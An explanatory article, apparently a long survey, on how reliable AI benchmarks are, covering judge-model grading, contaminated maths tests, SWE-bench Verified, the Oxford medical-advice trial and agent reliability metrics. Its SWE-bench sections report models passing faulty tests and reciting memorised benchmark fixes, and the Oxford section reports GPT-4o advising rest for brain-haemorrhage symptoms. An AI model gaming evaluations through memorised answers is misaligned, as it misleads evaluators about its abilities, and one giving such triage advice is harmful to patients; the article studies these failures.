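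In law, a human annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those about sources and 86% of those about support. The annotator was asked whether each verdict was right, so seeing the verdict may have influenced the answer. Fan and colleagues report no similar check for medicine or programming.

The 87.9% agreement for HalluHard's judge is weaker evidence of reliability if most claims are unsupported, because more agreement would then be expected by chance. Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.55 if 84% of the claims were unsupported and 0.76 if half were.

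The judge made mistakes in both directions. It rejected a reference to a physics article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. It also accepted a claim that a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" had set out a general rule about puns, though the human annotator found no such rule in the ruling. If the judge misgraded 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones, a measured rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 24%, and a measured 84% would mean about 95%. Such errors would make the benefit of search look smaller than it is, so they don't cast doubt on Claude's improvement in research and medicine. But a gap of two or three points between models could easily result from the judge's errors.

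### The same public questions every day

The students needed about ten hours to grade ten responses, which is why few groups grade long answers by hand. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did so for a small set of questions, which its staff put to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), covers 22 of the questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested.

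Full Fact wrote a benchmark answer to each question and graded the responses on five criteria: whether the claims were accurate, whether the response gave its sources and indicated uncertainty, whether the information was current, whether the answer stayed materially the same over time, and whether it was balanced on questions that matter to democracy.

Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. An earlier trial had worse results. Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims circulating online, even after the charity had published articles about them. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial. A recent hoax is a harder test than a long-running argument about voter ID, so the two results don't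 show that chatbots improved.

The weaknesses that the October report found were mostly in answers that were once true, or true somewhere else. Chatbots presented old figures and policies as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. This is the "confidence problem" in the report's subtitle. Readers get no sign that an answer may be out of date or may not apply where they live. The report doesn't measure calibration, because Full Fact graded whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty, not whether its stated confidence matched how often it was right.

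The models were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Daily repetition is a good way to find such failures. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer one day in ten has a 90% chance of passing a test on a single day, but would give about seven wrong answers in ten weeks of daily tests. Repetition doesn't identify the cause, though. The company may have updated the model, the web search may have returned different pages, or the model may have sampled another answer. Asking each question several times on the same day would provide a baseline for how much its answers vary by chance. With only 22 questions, the report is better at showing what kinds of error occur than how common they are.

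### Testing the product that voters use

Voters also ask chatbots for public information. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an automated analysis of press coverage, compared eight news outlets the day before the US midterm elections in November 2026. The outlets agreed that chatbots were giving voters bad election information, but the error rates they reported came from studies that asked different questions in different months. Readers therefore can't compare those rates directly or average them into one figure for chatbots.

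An error rate can also depend on whether the testers used the app that voters use or a developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into software. Fan and colleagues used developer interfaces to run the GPT and Claude models with search. A company's consumer app can add instructions, web search or a notice that sends voters to an official site, so the same model may answer differently there. In HalluHard, turning on search, one of these additions, halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate.

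A test meant to inform voters should therefore use the app itself. A tester who wants to find out how much the interface matters would have to put the same questions to the app and the developer interface on the same days, several times each.

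## New numbers, new questions and worn-out tests

A model may have seen last year's exam questions in training, or some of the right answers may have changed since. Either way, an old test becomes a poor measure of how the model handles new material. Evaluators can check by giving the model new questions of the same kind, but if its score falls, they still have to work out why.

Much of this work uses school mathematics. Leading models now prove research-level theorems, so school problems are useful for testing whether simple variants still cause errors, rather than whether the models can do mathematics.

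### Turning school problems into templates

The test portion of GSM8K, the set of school problems used in several of the earlier experiments, has 1,319 questions, all of them public. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Apple researchers, turned 100 of them into templates. The names and numbers in each template are variables with rules attached, for example that a division must leave no remainder. A program filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 tests of 100 questions each. Unlike a perturbation such as a typo, new numbers change the correct answer, but the steps of the solution stay the same.

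The researchers also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

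The table shows the accuracy of six of the 25 models in per cent.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

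Changing the numbers in questions lowered scores more than changing the names, but changing names and other nouns can also lower them. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced irrelevant nouns in GSM8K, and GPT-4o's score fell from 86.7% to 79.5%. They did not test any reasoning models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The irrelevant clause is their best evidence, because it caused by far the largest losses in the strongest models. Adding eight solved versions of the same problem to the prompt, all without the clause, mostly didn't help. But the study has no human scores, and some of the clauses could mislead a careful reader. One problem asks what Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". Exam questions rarely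 ask people to assume something that makes no difference. The newest model tested dates from September 2024, so the figures don't describe current models.

### Are the drops larger than chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that several of the results were not statistically significant. The original analysis compared the 50 new scores with the score on the original questions as if that score were exact, but 87% on 100 questions is an estimate with a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

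They reject those assumptions, which treat every answer as a weighted coin toss. In their view, a model would solve either every version of a problem or none, depending on whether it understood the problem, so its scores should hardly vary.

The published figures for Gemma 2 9B support part of each argument. If each answer independently had a 79.1% chance of being correct, scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The actual figure was 3.0, so the gap of more than 12 points between the model's best and worst sets is no larger than chance would produce. But the particular names and numbers do affect this model's answers, because a model that either understood a problem or didn't would have a standard deviation near zero. By the method Romanou and colleagues used for Brittlebench, about 54% of the variance comes from the names and numbers and the rest from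 some problems being harder than others.

The original questions may also have given some models an unfair advantage. Gemma's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, which is hard to explain by luck. For o1-preview the difference is 1.8 standard deviations, and for GPT-4o it is almost zero. The original score was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models, but they all answered the same 100 questions, so every model would have benefited if those questions happened to contain easy numbers.

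The new numbers were slightly larger. Gemma did 98.9% of its written calculations correctly on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new sets. For a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, a quarter of the model's drop.

The full results also contain a probable error. For five models, the base and chat versions have identical scores on the new questions, although two of these pairs differ by 13 and 17 points on the original questions.

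### New numbers in 2026

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (June 2026), Barker, Lakha and colleagues used software and a language model to change the numbers in arithmetic problems automatically. The model reads a problem and writes a formula for the answer. The software accepts the formula only if it gives the original answer with the original numbers. The model then proposes new numbers and lists the words to replace, and the software calculates the new answer. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the new version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

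The test started with 1,885 GSM8K questions that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had answered correctly. After strict checks, 732 of them had a usable new version. GPT-OSS answered 87.8% of the new versions correctly, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Google's Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more uniform problems, all three models scored between 96.6% and 100%.

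Barker and colleagues report GSM8K drops of 12 to 26 points, measured from 100%. That baseline is right only for GPT-OSS, which had solved the original version of every question used. Gemma 4 had solved 1,627 of the 2,000 questions in the full sample. GPT-OSS had missed 115 of the 2,000, so Gemma must have solved between 1,512 and 1,627 of the remaining 1,885, or 80% to 86%. If the 732 questions are typical of the 1,885, Gemma's real drop was between 6 and 12 points rather than 26. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1 a drop of 1 to 7 points rather than 19. The 732 may be easier than the rest, because simple wording is easier to convert, in which case the real drops were somewhat larger.

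Even for GPT-OSS, part of the 12-point drop could be chance. Questions that a model has answered correctly once include some it got right by luck. GPT-OSS scored 94.3% on the full sample, so a second run on the unchanged questions would probably score between 94.3% and 100%. Up to six of the 12 points could therefore appear even if the numbers in the questions stayed the same.

The scoring may also have missed correct answers. Gemma 4 scored 81.4% on the original questions, while the older and much smaller Gemma 2 9B scored 85.3% on GSM8K in Mirzadeh and colleagues' tests. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that some long answers were cut off or unreadable, which could make a correct solution look wrong.

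The study is therefore reasonable evidence that new numbers still cause some errors in open models, but it probably overstates how many. It did not test the leading commercial models. In the nonsense-text experiment, GPT-5.4 once wrote that 11 + 9 = 19, so strong models can still make simple mistakes, at least when they run without reasoning.

### Telling the causes of a drop apart

A model can score lower on a new test for three reasons:

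- **Contamination:** it remembers the old questions, so its old score was too high.
- **Difficulty:** the new questions are harder for everyone.
- **Failure to generalise:** it can solve a familiar form of the problem but not an unfamiliar one, even allowing for any extra difficulty.

To separate them, an evaluator needs a control group that has never seen the old test, such as people, or models that finished training before its publication. It also takes two new sets of questions. One matches the old test as closely as possible, and the other adds the change under study, here an irrelevant clause. Suppose the results are as follows:

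| | Old public questions | New matched questions | New questions with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 84% | 72% |
| Control group | 80% | 80% | 76% |

The control group did equally well on the old and the matched questions, so the matched ones are no harder. The model scored 6 points lower on the matched questions, most likely because of contamination. Adding the clause lowered the control group's score by 4 points, which measures the extra difficulty. It lowered the model's score by 12 points, and the 8 points beyond the extra difficulty suggest a failure to generalise. Without the control group and the matched set, one could attribute the model's total drop of 18 points entirely to contamination, to difficulty or to a failure to generalise.

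Small tests can't support this kind of calculation. With 1,000 questions in each set and one answer per question from the model and the group, the 8-point effect has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. With 100 questions in each set, the margin would be about 16 points, twice the effect.

Percentage points are also hard to compare when the model and the control group start from very different scores, so odds are safer. The clause lowered the control group's odds of a correct answer from 4:1 to about 3.2:1. The same proportional change in odds would take the model from 84% to 80.6%, leaving an unexplained loss of 8.6 points, close to the 8 above.

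This assumes that the same things are hard for the model and the control group. People make mistakes in long multiplication that a model may not, and they read past typos that confuse a model. Using both people and older models as control groups can correct for some of the peculiarities of each.

### GSM1k, a matched replacement test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems built at the data company Scale AI to match GSM8K. Human writers produced 2,108 candidates without help from language models. Other people solved each one without seeing the answer, and the team dropped any problem where the two solutions differed. It also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers resembled those in GSM8K. The project cost about $180,000.

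The team checked in three ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained before GSM8K appeared, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets, but this is a weak check because models of that age solve so few such problems.

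Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, while the leading 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. Results on GSM-Symbolic were similar, with clear losses for several Phi and Mistral models and almost none for GPT-4o. GSM1k's new problems are no harder for people, so overfitting to GSM8K explains the weaker models' losses better than a general inability to reason. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

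Memorised questions explain only part of the drop in scores. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K questions, as a sign of whether it had been trained on them. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had a large drop even though it assigned the text a relatively low probability. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their training data included a few of the questions, according to their developers. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions, for instance by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best.

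### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, which usually come from the original programmers' fix. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers removed unfair problems from an older version.

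In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The company had audited 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one problem's tests cover three bugs, but its description covers only one of them.

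The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 found hard. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Further progress would therefore depend increasingly on passing faulty tests.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has already seen the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per problem, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and the fix for one problem when given little more than the problem's ID number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

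Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two errors partly cancel out, to a degree that varies by model. OpenAI's examples prove that models had seen some of the material, but they don't establish how many points this added to any model's score.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, but retracted the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. A score of 80.3% therefore means that models were passing some of the broken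 tasks. They could do so without memorisation, because some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

### Would the maintainer accept the change?

Even a sound set of tests checks only whether a program works. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR had maintainers, the people who run a software project, review fixes written by models that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. METR notes that the models, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't show a fixed limit on what they can do.

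FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, makes the maintainer's decision the measure. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which has 150 tasks. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote them, spending over 40 hours on each. Grading combines several methods:

- Hidden tests check whether the change works and breaks nothing else. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the names that the solution uses, so that a different function name doesn't count as an error.
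- The model's own tests must fail on the old code. A test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the fault.
- Automatic limits check that the change doesn't touch unrelated files.
- A judge model assesses style and readability against the maintainer's written criteria.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and every other solution is scored by the weighted share of the remaining criteria it meets. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

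Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version, which also grades whether a change is good enough to merge. It reports results on two nested sets of tasks, one containing the 100 hardest.

Grading by a maintainer's standards brings back some of the strictness that OpenAI criticised. One task requires a new function to handle all warning messages. Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical, but the solution fails a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer could reasonably reject this solution, which arguably breaks the instruction to cover all warnings. But another maintainer might have accepted it, so the score partly measures how well a model anticipates one person's judgement.

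### Templates, dated questions and private sets

Templates are the easiest way to renew a test, since a program can produce unlimited new versions. They prevent a model from scoring with memorised answers, but they don't show whether it has learned only these types of problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems from templates with one extra condition. The model improved slightly on other templates of that kind but got worse on templates with two extra conditions. A developer could raise a model's template score by training it on similar problems without making it better at mathematics.

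An evaluator can also write questions about events after the model's training ended, such as the questions about the day's news that six chatbots answered with and without answer options. The model can't have memorised the answers, and this is the only one of these methods that tests whether it keeps up with changes in the world. But batches of questions vary in difficulty. If accuracy falls from 85% in May to 80% in June, the cause may be more obscure news in June rather than a change in the model. A control group that answers both batches would help separate the two explanations. The questions also become less useful over time, because the next model's training data may include the events.

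Private sets such as GSM1k and FrontierCode keep their questions out of training data unless someone leaks them. Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so Zhang and colleagues held back spare problems in case GSM1k leaked that way. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public, whereas outsiders have to trust Cognition's own checks of FrontierCode. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

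A private test set goes out of date like any other, because a change in the law can make its answers wrong even if the questions stay secret.

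## Medical exam scores and real users: the Oxford trial

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Someone who asks a chatbot about a stomach ache has to choose which facts to mention and then decide what to do with the reply. Medical exams don't test either step, and neither do the studies described earlier that used altered options and misspelled notes.

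In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. Their randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, gave the same medical scenarios to models alone, to people using those models and to people using their usual sources.

### Ten scenarios and four groups

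Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each describes the patient's lifestyle and medical history, so the reader has to work out which details matter. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on which of five courses of action was correct: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key for the conditions.

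The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults living in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The course of action counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was in the answer key, allowing for misspellings.

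### With and without a model

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | about 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. They are consistent with the trial's text, where the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. If a third of the model users named one, that ratio means 47% of the control group did.

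The models therefore made people worse at naming conditions and did not measurably improve their choice of care. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a difference is five to six points, so a small benefit or harm in their choice of care remains possible. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

The often-quoted fall from 94.9% to 34.5% applies only to naming conditions. On their own, the models chose the right course of action in little more than half of cases, ranging from 48.8% for Llama 3 to 64.7% for GPT-4o, so a participant who always copied the model's choice would still often have been wrong. The difference between Llama 3 alone and the people using it was not statistically significant.

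### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the knowledge disappeared.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned by the model in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The rate of naming a relevant condition fell by about 26 points on average between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. So in at least a third of conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition and the participant left it out of their answer. Part of the first drop may come from the scoring, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to contain a correct one, and a model answering alone may list more than it would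 in a chat. The comparison between model users and the control group doesn't have this problem, because both groups filled in the same form.

To find out why the models missed conditions, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of these they added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

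The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming example, two participants with the brain haemorrhage case told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), lists such reactions to slight variations in the question among the trial's main findings. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important sign of this condition, so the pair is not a clean test of rewording.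 With one conversation each, random sampling could also have contributed to the difference. The first answer was still dangerous, because the symptoms both participants described already called for urgent care.

The second loss occurred when participants had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some participants did better, including one who guided Llama 3 to the correct conclusion after it first misinterpreted the symptoms in a conversation about kidney pain.

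### Exam questions as a substitute

To see whether an exam would have predicted these results, the researchers took 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the ten scenarios from MedQA, the benchmark whose answer options Bedi and colleagues altered. The researchers then compared each model's score on a topic with the results of the people who had used that model for the matching scenario.

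The models' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Exam scores and user results were also largely uncorrelated, so the exam didn't predict which scenarios would go badly.

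The missing correlation is weaker evidence than the gap in scores. Some topics had few questions, with only six for tinnitus and ten for the brain haemorrhage. A score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points, and that much noise can hide a real relationship. The comparison is also between topics, so it doesn't show whether a model with a better exam score helps its users more, and three models are too few to test that.

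### Simulated patients as a substitute

Developers often replace human testers with a second model that plays the user, as in HalluHard and τ-bench. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial this way. GPT-4o played a patient without medical knowledge, read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each model, for 300 conversations in all.

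The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. They also varied too little to represent a group of different people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or all ten chose the wrong care.

For choosing care, simulated patients' scores predicted human scores only weakly. The slope was between 0.20 and 0.33 depending on the model, so where simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, people did only two or three points better. The slope slightly understates the agreement because simulated scores jump between 0% and 100% while human scores vary less. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and human scores.

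Other studies found similar problems outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran τ-bench with 451 real people and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and rarely showed frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people.

Evaluators can't correct simulated-user results by subtracting a constant, because the error varies with task difficulty and user group. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulation overestimated the agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian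 English.

Simulation is popular partly because it is cheap, but human testers need not be expensive. The 1,298 participants in the Oxford trial cost £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' work or the software.

### Written scenarios and models from 2024

The participants were not ill. They read a description of symptoms and passed on parts of it, whereas a patient can check where it hurts and answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. A patient may also be frightened, in pain or unable to describe a symptom, so the trial can't show whether real patients would do better or worse. The control group's result may also depend on the country, since British participants could use a free public website written to help people assess symptoms.

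The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but did not say whether users would benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results would grow.

### Newer models without users

Researchers have also tested newer models working alone. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool. The tool underestimated the urgency in 51.6% of its answers to emergencies, but those answers came from only four cases, each in 16 variants.

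Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original exam-style prompt, 81.8% of the answers were within the range the answer key accepts. This figure can't be compared with the 56.3% from Oxford, because the cases differ and the key often accepts two levels of urgency.

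The format of the answer changed the results for the four emergencies. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompt, which requires a letter as the answer. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient's message and let the models answer freely, the share rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same messages with a letter. All the free answers that counted as failures recommended same-day care, which the judge models scored as "within 24–48 hours" instead of "emergency department now".

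In an earlier experiment with an asthma case, the effect was the opposite. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could write freely. A single figure for how often chatbots miss emergencies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the answer format.

### Newer models with real patients

Several 2026 studies let people with real symptoms talk to a model. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, from Google. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people discussed their symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four kept asking for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

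The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so this is good evidence that asking questions helps. Doctors have long relied on questioning patients too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and hearing the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

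In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's medical system AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients of a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an appointment, while a doctor watched. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study had no control group. The treating doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the final diagnosis used to score it.

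These figures look far better than Oxford's 34.5%, but they measure an earlier step:

| Study | Who described the symptoms | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | People with a written scenario | The model mentioned a relevant condition | 66% to 73% |
| Bean and colleagues | People with a written scenario | The person named a relevant condition | under 34.5% |
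| Breda and colleagues, interviewing versions | People with their own symptoms | The diagnosis was among the model's top five | 72% to 78% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Clinic patients | The diagnosis was on the model's list | 90% |

The two Google studies should be compared with the first row. They suggest that less information is lost between patient and model when the model conducts an interview, though the cases and the scoring differ too much to say how much less. Neither study measured what patients would have concluded or done on their own, which is where the largest loss occurred in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford drop largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users, but that explains only the first of the two losses.

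In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two structured assistants before a doctor's appointment. Those with a structured assistant more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This doesn't show that they could correctly judge how urgent a symptom is.

A Chinese trial listed by Syfrah (2025), a directory of clinical trials, comes closer to repeating the Oxford comparison. Its 6,360 planned participants each read one of 48 scenarios, guess the cause and the right level of care, consult either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answer again. Comparing the two answers would show how often people correct a wrong guess after consulting the tool and how often they give up a right one. The trial ended in July 2025, but its entry, last updated that November, contains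 no results.

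## Measuring several kinds of reliability in one test

The Oxford trial, Brittlebench and AA-Omniscience each measured one kind of failure, with different questions and mostly different models. Their results can't show whether a model that handles typos well also declines to answer when it lacks the information. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University measured several kinds of reliability on the same tasks. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. All the models worked as agents, which can browse the web, open files or change records in a database.

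The tasks come from two existing benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that usually take several steps, such as finding a web page, reading a spreadsheet and doing a calculation. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. In the airline tasks from τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of these 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

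### How the Princeton team scored reliability

Consistency is how similar an agent's repeated runs of the same task are. If the agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs of task $t$, its outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent took the same kinds of action equally often, whether it took them in the same order, and how much its cost and running time varied.

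Robustness is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. The researchers tested three kinds of change in separate rounds. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in the style of a hurried user. Software made tools fail, for instance by timing out. It also changed the format of the data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.

For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between that confidence $c_i$ (as a fraction) and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

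$$P = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

The researchers also report two parts of predictability separately, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means that the ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than chance.

Safety in this study means that failures do little damage. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of runs with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

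The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

### Better accuracy, slightly better reliability

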